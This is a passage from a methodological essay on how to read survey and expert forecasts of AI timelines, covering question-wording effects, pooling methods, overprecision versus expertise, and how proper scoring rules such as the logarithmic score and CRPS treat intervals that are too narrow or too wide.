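*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines without human help can do every task better and at lower cost than people. When respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for years, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. When they were given years and asked for probabilities, the medians were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The second format put both the 10% and 50% points twice as far away, which widened the gap between them from 15 years to 30. In both formats, though, the 50% point was four times as far off as the 10% point. Judging by these medians, the wording moved the centre of the distribution but didn't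 change its relative width, at least in the lower half.

Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found the same doubling, with even odds at 17 years under one wording and 34 under the other. They do not know which wording is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Because the two groups have different centres, combining them adds spread that comes from the wording of the questionnaire.

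The gap was even larger between two descriptions of what seems to be nearly the same event. Some respondents forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. The pooled forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also shown gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues can't say why. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence, which was framed around tasks, included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation, which was framed around occupations, came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some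 may also have answered about when firms would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be feasible.

The wording seems to have affected relative width here as well. With fixed probabilities, the median answers for full automation were 40, 70 and 100 years. The 90% point is 2.5 times as far away as the 10% point, compared with 10 times for high-level machine intelligence. The narrower ratio seems more likely to come from people thinking in decades and choosing round numbers than from greater knowledge, since it is hard to believe that researchers know much more about the date of the more distant milestone.

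#### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers to get a full probability distribution. A gamma curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and has a long right tail. Two numbers determine its shape, so it can pass through any two of a person's points but usually not all three. They chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, so a miss of 5 percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 95%.

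In the worst cases, Adamczewski shows, the gamma curve can't fit all three of a respondent's answers. It tends to match two and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later date from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000. An analyst looking at that curve would have judged the person far too sure. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every answer, the pooled forecast barely changed, because errors in individual curves largely cancel out in a large group. But anyone using these data to identify overprecise individuals should start from the three raw answers.

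Some of the tail lies beyond the last date respondents were asked about. In the fixed-year version of the full automation question, that date was 50 years away, and the median answer for it was 10%. So for the typical respondent in that half of the survey, the shape of the curve determines how the remaining 90% is spread over later dates.

#### From many curves to one

The pooling method matters far more. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities that people's curves gave for each year. Adamczewski instead took the median probability for each year, and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. The last column of the table shows the number of years from 2023 to the 80% date divided by the number of years from 2023 to the 20% date.

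| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 11 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 29 |
| Tasks and occupations combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 3 |

Adamczewski's calculation puts the midpoint for occupations at 2110, not 2116. The same respondents can appear more than three, or even nine, times as uncertain in one row as in another. The pooling isn't the only difference between the bottom row and the others, but Adamczewski found that the median produced a more concentrated forecast than the mean for every milestone he checked.

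Suppose, for example, that three forecasters are each sure of the date to within a year, and their dates are 2035, 2050 and 2100. Averaging their probabilities gives a one-third chance by 2036 and a two-thirds chance by 2051, so the pooled quartiles are 65 years apart. The median probability is zero until 2050 and then jumps to 100%, as if the group were certain of that year. Averaging widens the pooled forecast when people disagree, while taking the median discards most of the disagreement. Neither method shows how sure each forecaster was. In the real survey, disagreement about full automation was extreme, with one large cluster of respondents giving probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another giving probabilities near one.

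Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, so an ordinary average barely changes when one person becomes ten times as sceptical. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This larger drop is right if the sceptic has good grounds for 0.1%, and a mistake if the sceptic is overprecise, so choosing a method means assuming which is true, when an analyst might hope to learn that from the data. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because many of the fitted curves give probabilities indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and a single such value decides the result.

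He is much surer that a summary should show the range of opinion. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Published charts can mislead readers about this range. The band that Grace and colleagues drew around their pooled forecast is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because more people took part, which made the estimate of the average more precise even though the respondents' forecasts had not converged.

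### What LEAP asks

The Forecasting Research Institute usually asks members of its LEAP panel for quartiles, and for some milestones it asks them to assume the event happens by a certain date. Quartiles are easy to explain and score. But they leave half the probability outside the stated range, and any statement about that half depends on a curve the analyst chooses.

In the spring 2026 forecasts of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, the estimated chances of very early or very late arrival depend heavily on the curve fitted to the experts' quartiles. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the time until a part fails, passes almost exactly through the quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 and gives about a 5% chance of AGI by 2030. A lognormal curve with the same outer quartiles and a median about a year earlier gives less than 2%. The 90th percentile falls around 2081 on the first curve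 and 2090 on the second. The quartiles alone allow any chance by 2030 from zero to 25%, so a government that wanted to know how likely these experts think AGI is in the next few years would have to ask them directly.

The panel's first report, in 2025, had a different problem. The institute had described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cancer treatments on its own. The moderate one lies between them. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, and the institute published these predicted shares of the panel as the chances that experts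 gave to the scenarios.

In November 2025 a reader objected online that this was wrong in two ways. First, a scenario can be the best match without being a good one, so if AI fell short of even the slow scenario, panelists would still have to choose "slow". Second, the percentages were forecasts of votes, so a panelist who expects 30% of the votes to go to "slow" will answer 30% whether she is nearly certain of that share or thinks it barely more likely than not.

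The second mistake matters most for anyone trying to judge how sure the experts were. Suppose one panelist is certain that AI in 2030 will fall on the border between the moderate and rapid scenarios, so that the votes will split evenly. Another has no idea which of the two will occur but is sure that the panel will then vote unanimously. Both should expect each scenario to get 50% of the votes, although only the first is certain about the state of AI. An expected share of the votes equals the probability of a scenario only if the panelists are sure to agree when the time comes.

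The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report and online summary, which now describe the 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". One participating forecaster admitted misreading the question too. Another complaint remained unresolved. The critic thought the slow scenario already described very capable AI, which could have pushed answers upwards. A defender of the survey replied that if the experts had seen it that way, they would have expected more than 28% of the panel to choose it. The critic answered that results from a single wording can't show how much the wording mattered. That seems right, given how answers differed between two wordings in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

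### When two widths are comparable

Anyone who wants to treat a difference in width as a difference in certainty should first check the following:

- Whether the forecasts concern the same event under the same conditions. Dropping the condition "before 2100" was enough to raise the LEAP experts' ratio from 3 to 4.
- Whether each width belongs to one person or to a group, and how the analyst pooled the group. A mean of probabilities includes disagreement, and a median mostly leaves it out.
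- Which points the forecasters stated and which came from a curve. It is safest to compare only the stated points, at the same percentiles.
- How the forecasters gave their answers. In Haran and colleagues' experiments, direct ranges were between half and three-quarters as wide as ranges from bins, so a difference of less than a factor of two could come from the format alone. Nobody has measured the effect for AI timelines.
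- Whether the number describes uncertainty about the event at all. A band around a survey average and an expected share of votes do not.

Kokotajlo's ratio of roughly 4 in early 2026 and the LEAP experts' ratio of 3 fail most of these checks. Kokotajlo's comes from one person's forecast of TED-AI and uses interpolated quartiles, while the LEAP ratio comes from a group's forecast of AGI and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The difference between the ratios is too small to show who was surer. Marta and Joel gave the same percentiles for the same event at the same time, so if they also answered in the same format, the difference between their ratios of 1.6 and 4 is probably real.

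## What expertise does to a distribution

Even if Marta's intervals really are narrower than Joel's, she may know more than he does or may only be surer. Knowledge ought to move the centre of her distribution closer to the truth and, because her errors are now smaller, let her narrow the spread in the same proportion. Suppose her errors are bell-shaped and her 90% intervals are calibrated. If she learns enough to halve her errors, she can halve her intervals and still be right 90% of the time. If she halves the intervals without learning anything, her hit rate falls to 59%. If she halves her errors but leaves the intervals alone, her hit rate rises to 99.9%, but her forecasts are vaguer than they need to be.

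Width alone is therefore not evidence of either expertise or overprecision. The errors have to be compared with the widths of the intervals. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) divides the distance between the true value and the middle of the interval by the interval's width. If the result is 0.5 or less, the interval contains the truth. For example, the United Nations had 159 members in 1987. Someone who guessed 120 to 140 was off by 29 with an interval 20 wide, a ratio of about 1.5. Someone who guessed 130 to 132 was off by 28 with an interval 2 wide, a ratio of 14. Both knew about equally little, but the second person claimed to know far more.

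### Experts and novices with similar hit rates

Yaniv and Foster asked 131 people, in three groups, 42 general-knowledge questions. One group picked a range from ready-made scales that ran from very coarse to very fine, another gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. For each answer, the researchers divided the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the range's width. People's median ratios averaged 0.7, 1.1 and 0.7 in the three groups. A calibrated person with bell-shaped errors who gave 95% intervals would have a median ratio of about 0.17.

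People still gave wider intervals when they knew less. For a typical person, the correlation between the width of an interval and the size of its error was between 0.71 and 0.82. In the group with ready-made scales, the hit rate stayed between 37% and 56% on every scale except the coarsest, which covered the whole range and so couldn't miss. People seem to have aimed at a fairly steady ratio of error to width, as the loss formula that Yaniv and Foster had proposed two years earlier predicts.

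A steady ratio could hide expertise. When Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker asked business managers for 90% intervals on questions about their own industries, between 38% and 58% of the intervals contained the truth, about as poor a result as lay people get. Yaniv and Foster pointed out that the managers' intervals might still have been narrower and closer to the truth than lay people's, which a hit rate would not show.

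McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv tested this idea in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008) with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone gave 90% intervals for the same 40 questions. Twenty were about the university, such as the share of first-year students living off campus, and twenty were about the technology industry, such as the number of personal computers shipped in 2001. Each group was therefore expert on one half and novice on the other, so general differences between the groups, such as age or caution, could not be mistaken for an effect of expertise. The researchers told participants to expect about four of the 40 answers to fall outside their intervals, but on average about 24 did.

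On the half of the questions that asked for percentages, the experts' intervals were narrower than the novices' and their midpoints were closer to the truth. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so the experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a gap too small to be statistically reliable.

The other questions asked for quantities. Experts were again closer to the truth, but their intervals were not reliably narrower, and contained the true answer 43% of the time, against 36% for novices. The students gave narrower intervals than the professionals even about the technology industry. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers caused this. The true answers averaged more than 27 billion for the industry questions and about 12,000 for the university questions, and someone who knows little may find it hard to make an interval wide enough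 when the answer could be in the billions. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, and it would matter for forecasts of quantities that grow by large multiples, such as the computing power used to train AI models.

They then showed the percentage questions to 136 other students and asked how many of each group's intervals would contain the truth. The students expected 75% for experts and 48% for novices, which was nearly right for the novices but far too high for the experts. They also correctly predicted that the experts' intervals would be narrower and better centred. Perhaps they thought better centring would more than make up for the narrowness, or perhaps they didn't notice that narrowness lowers the hit rate while better centring raises it. They overestimated the hit rate just as much for fellow students answering questions about their own university, so experts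 probably overestimate their own hit rates too.

Earlier comparisons don't all fit this pattern. Önkal and three colleagues found in 2003 that currency professionals made better point forecasts than well-informed amateurs, but the two groups' intervals were about equally wide. Both groups' 90% intervals contained the truth between 40% and 56% of the time. A 1982 study by Tomassini and three colleagues found that auditors' 98% intervals for account balances contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were if anything too wide. But the experimenters had first trained the auditors to give probability distributions, so their skill at setting intervals may not have come from auditing. Across the studies, expertise usually reduces error but doesn't necessarily improve the ratio of error to interval width.

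A person can be both expert and overprecise. Her errors may be smaller than other people's but still larger than her intervals allow for. If an expert's errors are a third the size of a novice's and her intervals are also a third as wide, she knows much more than the novice and is exactly as overprecise. So someone who defends a narrow AI timeline because the forecaster works at a leading laboratory, and someone who distrusts it because people's intervals are usually too narrow, may both be right.

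### Four forecasters

Suppose four people forecast the month in which an AI system will first reach a given score on each of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Each gives a 90% interval with a best guess in the middle. Nadia and Oscar know the field well, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 months. Ruth and Theo know little, and their errors follow one with a standard deviation of 12 months. Nadia and Ruth give intervals that are the right width for their errors. Oscar and Theo give intervals a third as wide as they should be, which produces a hit rate close to the one McKenzie and colleagues observed.

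| Forecaster | Median error | Width of 90% interval | Hit rate | Median error ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, knowledgeable and calibrated | 2.7 months | 13 months | 90% | 0.2 |
| Oscar, knowledgeable and overprecise | 2.7 months | 4.4 months | 42% | 0.6 |
| Ruth, ignorant and calibrated | 8.1 months | 39 months | 90% | 0.2 |
| Theo, ignorant and overprecise | 8.1 months | 13 months | 42% | 0.6 |

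Before any benchmark resolves, an observer can compare Nadia and Theo only by the widths of their forecasts, which are identical. Once benchmarks resolve, he can quickly tell them apart by their hit rates. If he has ten independent questions and calls a forecaster calibrated for getting seven or more hits, he will misjudge Nadia about 1% of the time and Theo about 7%.

Hit rate also separates Nadia from Oscar, whose errors are the same size, and Ruth from Theo. It doesn't separate Nadia from Ruth, who are both right 90% of the time, or Oscar from Theo, who are both right 42% of the time. The observer can tell those pairs apart by the size of their errors. He can also use the width of their forecasts, but only because he already knows that the two people in each pair have the same hit rate.

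Oscar and Ruth differ in every column. It is hard to say who is the better forecaster, and different scoring formulas rank them differently. But Oscar is more useful to anyone who has his record, because tripling the width of his intervals turns them into Nadia's. No adjustment will do that for Ruth's intervals, because she lacks the knowledge. Someone who learns that an expert is overprecise should therefore keep the expert's central estimate and widen the range around it, instead of turning to a better calibrated person who knows less.

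Without a track record, the incentives favour Oscar and Theo. McKenzie and colleagues note that a listener can see at once how informative an interval is, but may wait years to find out whether it contains the truth, and would need many intervals to judge the forecaster's calibration.

A narrow interval can also be a good or a bad sign depending on whether one is comparing questions or people. In five experiments with general-knowledge questions, *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that people were right more often on questions that drew narrower intervals, but that people who gave narrower intervals were right less often. If forecasters as a group give narrower ranges for a coding benchmark than for a robotics benchmark, they probably know more about coding. But if Marta gives a narrower range than Joel for the same event, that is, if anything, a slight reason to expect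 hers to miss.

### When a forecaster earns a narrow interval

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people whose narrow intervals are justified. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from several American programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), they studied four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver, who had on average 26 years of experience. Over several months, two of the four gave 50% and 75% intervals for the coming high and low temperatures. Across 132 forecasts, the 50% intervals contained the actual temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% intervals 73.5% of the time.

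The forecasters' 50% intervals were 6.2 degrees Fahrenheit wide on average, while intervals calculated from the previous five years' temperatures for the same month were 14.8 degrees wide. The best guesses of all four forecasters were off by 3.8 degrees on average, and the historical median was off by 8.9. The forecasters' knowledge therefore shrank their errors and their intervals by almost the same factor, to about 43% and 42% of what the historical record alone gave.

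But their skill was narrower than this suggests. For temperatures about 24 hours ahead, their 50% intervals contained the actual temperature only 39% of the time and their 75% intervals 67%, because they had made them barely wider than their 12-hour intervals. The other two forecasters instead gave the probability that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width around their best guess. On average they gave 60% to ranges of 5 degrees and 80% to ranges of 9 degrees, but the temperature fell inside those ranges only 46% and 66% of the time. These two had the same kind of job in the same office and had been giving the public probabilities of rain for years. Their results suggest that even long practice with good feedback may not carry over to a slightly different question, although with only two people on each task, the difference could be personal, and laboratory studies usually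 find that people do better when they judge a given range.

Forecasting further ahead also makes it riskier to rely on the past. Wilks, in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, found that the American government's long-range outlooks were much too cool and too dry. This location error came from relying too heavily on the past, since the years in question were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 baseline.

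Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about how far to trust professional intuition, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) to judge it by how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. Without the constant practice and quick, clear feedback that weather forecasters get, experience can increase people's confidence but not improve their judgment. Prims and Moore give the example of police officers, who grow more confident over the years that they can spot lies, even though they often wait years for a verdict, which may be weak evidence of whether the suspect lied when arrested.

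| Condition | Tomorrow's temperature | Scores on AI benchmarks | Arrival of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | One or two a day | Many a year | One ever |
| Quick feedback | Within a day or so | Within months or a few years | None before the event |
| Clear outcome | A thermometer reading | Usually a published score | Fair-minded judges may differ by years |
| Stable conditions | Mostly | Only while the pace of progress holds | Unknown |

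Benchmark forecasts meet the first three conditions reasonably well. Someone who writes down thirty intervals in January can count how many held the following January and adjust. They do worse on the fourth condition, because a change in the pace of AI progress moves many scores in the same direction at once. If her thirty errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they provide only about as much evidence as three independent errors would of whether she tends to expect progress too early or too late. A good record from a steady period may therefore justify narrow intervals only while that period lasts. Similarly, the long-range climate outlooks would have done better if the 1990s had resembled the preceding decades.

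The arrival of human-level AI meets none of the four conditions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared AI timelines with a list of conditions that help or hinder expert judgment, including whether the task repeats, whether it can be broken into parts and whether experts agree on what they are looking at. They thought the only clearly favourable condition was that people expect and tolerate some errors. They advised breaking the problem into parts and practising on related questions that do provide feedback.

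This is sensible advice, but practice on one kind of question may not transfer to another. Skill does persist on questions of the same kind. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year of a geopolitical tournament and the next. But when Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give well-calibrated probabilities, the training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals with real skill at short-range judgments may be just as confident about long-range ones, for which feedback is late and sparse. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is evidence that Marta understands AI progress, so her central estimate deserves more weight. It is much weaker evidence that a span of four and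 a half years in the 2030s is wide enough.

Armstrong and Sotala are better known for their mistaken claim that expert predictions of human-level AI looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, and some people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong later regrouped the data, 54% of the predictions by researchers working on AGI lay 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, though, and don't show which group was more accurate.

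### Knowing the mechanism

A defender of narrow timelines can reply that feedback is only one way to justify confidence. Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead to the minute, without feedback on that eclipse, because they know how the moon moves. Someone who understands what drives AI progress might likewise be able to predict when something that has never happened before will occur.

This is a good reply in principle, and Armstrong and Sotala accept a version of it. They distinguish forecasts that treat AI as a matter of "grind", meaning a known amount of work and money, from forecasts that depend on insights nobody has had yet. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Publishers' release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Armstrong and Sotala object that many forecasters assume AI is grind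 without arguing for it, for instance by giving the year in which computers will match the brain's processing power. Armstrong and Sotala thought the case for copying a human brain in software was one of the few that justified the assumption.

Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close, and said any forecast would need much wider error bars than a forecast of grind. A forecaster who studied only how fast human mathematicians were approaching such a problem could also miss a new source of progress, such as AI.

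AI may since have made insight more like grind, because a company can now buy more attempts at a hard problem by running more machines. But this is a claim about the mechanism, and a forecaster who relies on it has to support it.

Astronomers have also had more feedback than the eclipse comparison suggests. Nobody has observed the eclipse being forecast, but astronomers have tested the laws that govern it on thousands of others. A mechanism can substitute for feedback on the final event only to the extent that people have tested its parts. The AI Futures Project's model, in which AI's speed-up of programming grows at a steady pace, has parts that researchers can check every few months, such as the doubling time on which its dates depend. But these checks can't test whether automated research will lead to AI that beats experts in every field, because no one has yet observed that step.

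A forecaster should also allow for the chance that the mechanism is wrong. Suppose Marta has a model that puts a 90% chance on human-level AI arriving between 2034 and 2039, and she is 70% sure that the model is right. If it is wrong, she would give those years a 15% chance. Her overall probability is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 68%, so the model's 90% interval is only a 68% interval for her. Even if the model gave those years a 99% chance, she would have to be about 89% sure of the model to call it a 90% interval. Astronomers can easily be that sure of the laws of motion, but forecasters would need very strong evidence to be that sure of a model of AI progress that is a few years old and whose final steps no one has seen.

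## Scores that separate knowledge from false confidence

A forecaster who claims to understand what drives AI progress can support the claim with a record of resolved forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends what is now a standard rule in statistics for judging such a record, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. An observer first excludes the forecasters whose stated probabilities don't match what happens. Among the rest, the one with the narrowest distributions knows the most.

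### The percentile histogram

A hit rate checks one interval per question, but a full distribution contains intervals at every level. To check them all at once, an observer notes the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If Nadia gave a 70% chance that some AI system would reach a benchmark score by the end of June, and one reached it on 30 June, the outcome fell at her 70th percentile. A calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions, because a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of her distributions. A bar chart of them, the percentile histogram, is then flat. (Statisticians call it a PIT histogram, for "probability integral transform".)

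When a chart of how many outcomes fall in each tenth of a forecaster's distributions isn't flat, its shape suggests what is wrong. If the distributions are bell-shaped and half as wide as her errors justify, the chart is U-shaped, with 26% of outcomes in the lowest tenth, 26% in the highest, and only about 5% in each of the two middle tenths. If the width is right but the centre is one standard deviation too early, the chart is lopsided, with 39% in the highest tenth and 1% in the lowest. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

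A U-shape can also appear when forecasts are too late in one field and too early in another. Someone who expects coding milestones one standard deviation too late and robotics milestones one standard deviation too early will find 20% of outcomes in each outer tenth, even if every distribution has a sensible width. Separate charts for the two fields would reveal this. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, warns that the number of bars also matters when there are few questions. Ten or twenty bars suit a record of hundreds of forecasts, but with ten forecasts it is better to mark each outcome's percentile on a line.

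A flat chart doesn't prove that a forecaster is good, either. Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters over 10,000 rounds, and all four produced flat charts. Each round of the simulation picked a state, such as today's weather, and drew an outcome from a bell curve centred on it. The ideal forecaster sees the state and gives exactly that curve. The "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and gives the same wide curve every time. The "unfocused" forecaster sees the state but blends in a second curve, one unit too high or too low at random. The fourth forecaster, named after the researcher Hamill, hands each forecast to one of three students. One student always aims too high, one aims too low, and one gives too wide a curve.

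| Forecaster | Hit rate, 50% intervals | Hit rate, 90% intervals | Average width, 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |

Only the widths tell them apart, which is why the rule also requires sharpness. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest sufficiently calibrated forecaster must be the ideal one. They could not prove it in general, and found that a flat chart alone is too weak a condition, since a forecaster can have one even if her distributions are narrower on average than the true ones. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) proves a weak form of the conjecture. So an unusually narrow forecaster with a flat chart is probably knowledgeable, but she may be too narrow on some kinds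 of question and too wide on others.

### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score from reporting what she believes. Many natural rules aren't proper. Suppose a tournament paid in proportion to the probability density a forecaster placed on the true value. If her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and she states a standard deviation of s, her expected payment is proportional to 1/√(1 + s²). This is highest when s is zero, so she would expect to earn the most by naming a single value with complete certainty.

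Three proper rules are in common use, and for all of them a lower score is better. In the formulas, x is the outcome.

Logarithmic score = −ln f(x)

Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) = ∫ (F(y) − 1[y ≥ x])² dy

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the nearer end of the interval, if x is outside)

In the logarithmic score, f(x) is the density the forecaster placed on the outcome. In the CRPS, F(y) is the probability she gave to values up to y, and 1[y ≥ x] is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The score measures how far her cumulative curve lies from this step, which is the curve of a perfect forecast. In the interval score, l and u are the ends of the interval and α is the probability left outside it. The penalty for each year the outcome falls outside the interval is 20 points for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval.

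The interval score is the easiest to apply to Marta and Joel, whose quartiles are 4.5 and 15 years apart. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2036, Marta scores 4.5 and Joel 15. If it arrives at the end of 2045, Marta misses by 6.5 years and scores 4.5 + 4 × 6.5 = 30.5, while Joel still scores 15. Marta does better for any arrival between spring 2032 and early 2042. She also does better on the logarithmic score over roughly the same range, because her lognormal curve is higher than Joel's there.

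The interval score uses only the two points a forecaster stated, so it suits the quartiles that LEAP collects. The logarithmic score needs a probability density, so it depends on the curve an analyst has drawn through those points. It also becomes infinite if the forecaster gave the outcome no probability. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) explains that some statisticians welcome this because it makes people think carefully about unlikely events, while others object that it forces forecasters to invent tiny probabilities to avoid an infinite loss.

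The CRPS is measured in the units of the thing forecast, so a few distant milestones with errors in decades can outweigh many near ones with errors in months. Scoring the logarithm of the waiting time avoids this. For timelines, the CRPS has the advantage that it adds up a separate score for each date, so people learn the scores for past dates before the event happens. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, Joel will have a penalty of about 0.08 years, or one month, for the probability he put on those five years, and Marta will have almost none. But Joel should expect a total penalty of about nine years, so five years of waiting would give very little evidence about whose forecast is better.

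### What it costs to be too narrow or too wide

Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and she states a bell curve centred on her best guess with a standard deviation of s. For an error e, her logarithmic score is ln s + e²/(2s²), plus a constant of 0.92. The average of e² is 1, so her expected score is

ln s + 1/(2s²) + 0.92

This is lowest when s = 1, as it should be for a proper rule.

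The CRPS has an equivalent form that makes its average easy to find. It equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from her forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. The outcome and a draw differ by a bell-shaped amount with variance s² + 1, and two draws differ by one with variance 2s². The average size of a bell-shaped quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected CRPS is

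√(2/π) × √(s² + 1) − s/√π

| Stated standard deviation | Hit rate of 90% intervals | Expected logarithmic score | Expected CRPS | Expected interval score (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 2.23 | 0.610 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.42 | 0.564 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 1.74 | 0.656 | 6.6 |

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is 0.81 for stating half the true width and 0.32 for stating double. Under the CRPS, the penalties are 0.046 for half and 0.092 for double. The second is exactly twice the first because the CRPS penalty is the area under the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the true one. That area is the same whether the forecast states 2 when the truth is 1 or states 1 when the truth is 2, and it doubles when both widths double. Stating 1 when the truth is 2 therefore carries twice the penalty of stating 0.5 when the truth is 1. The interval score for 90% intervals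 lies between the two rules, with nearly equal penalties for halving and doubling.

Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS penalizes narrowness less than width for a distribution of any shape that is stretched or shrunk in this way. The logarithmic score penalizes width less for bell curves and several other families, including lognormal curves when their spread changes on the log scale, but for some families it penalizes narrowness less. The choice of score affected rankings when Buchweitz and colleagues scored teams in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths in the United States. The model CovidComplete came sixth on the logarithmic score and second on the CRPS, while Oliver Wyman's Navigator fell from fourth to eighth. Teams with narrow distributions generally ranked at least as high on the CRPS as on the logarithmic score.

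Under a proper scoring rule, the true distribution gets the best score on average. Propriety doesn't determine which of two wrong distributions should score better, and real forecasters are always somewhat wrong. The four imaginary benchmark forecasters, whose errors and widths are in months, show how much the ranking can depend on which proper rule is used.

| Forecaster | Expected logarithmic score | Expected CRPS (months) | Expected interval score, 90% (months) |
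|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, knowledgeable and calibrated | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17 |
| Oscar, knowledgeable and overprecise | 5.7 | 2.6 | 34 |
| Ruth, ignorant and calibrated | 3.9 | 6.8 | 50 |
| Theo, ignorant and overprecise | 6.8 | 7.8 | 101 |

Nadia ranks first and Theo last under every rule. Ruth clearly beats Oscar on the logarithmic score but loses to him by an even wider margin on the CRPS, where his overprecision worsens his score by only a third of a month. A tournament that ranks AI forecasters by CRPS may therefore place badly overprecise people near the top. Anyone looking for overprecision should use the logarithmic score or examine the widths of the forecasts separately.

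### The stretching test

To judge the widths separately, an observer can keep each central estimate, multiply the width of every distribution by the same factor, and rescore the forecaster's whole record. He tries many factors and picks the one with the best score. A factor near 1 means the widths were about right, a factor of 2 means they should have been twice as large, and a factor below 1 means the forecaster was too cautious.

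For bell curves scored with the logarithmic rule, the observer can calculate the best stretching factor directly by dividing each error by the standard deviation the forecaster stated, squaring the results, averaging them and taking the square root. Nadia and Ruth get a factor of 1, and Oscar and Theo get 3. The factor therefore doesn't measure knowledge, which shows up in the score after stretching. Oscar's logarithmic score improves from 5.7 to 2.8, the same as Nadia's, while Theo's improves only to 3.9, the same as Ruth's. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) has the similar aim of recalibrating published forecasts to make better use of the correct part of the forecaster's information.

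The test can make location error look like overprecision. If a forecaster's widths are right but every distribution is centered one standard deviation too late, the best stretch factor is √2, or about 1.4, although shifting the distributions earlier would improve the score much more. The observer should first find the shift that gives the best score and then the best stretch, using the logarithm of the waiting time for dates. On that scale, stretching by a factor k raises the forecaster's width ratio to the power k, so a factor of 2 squares it.

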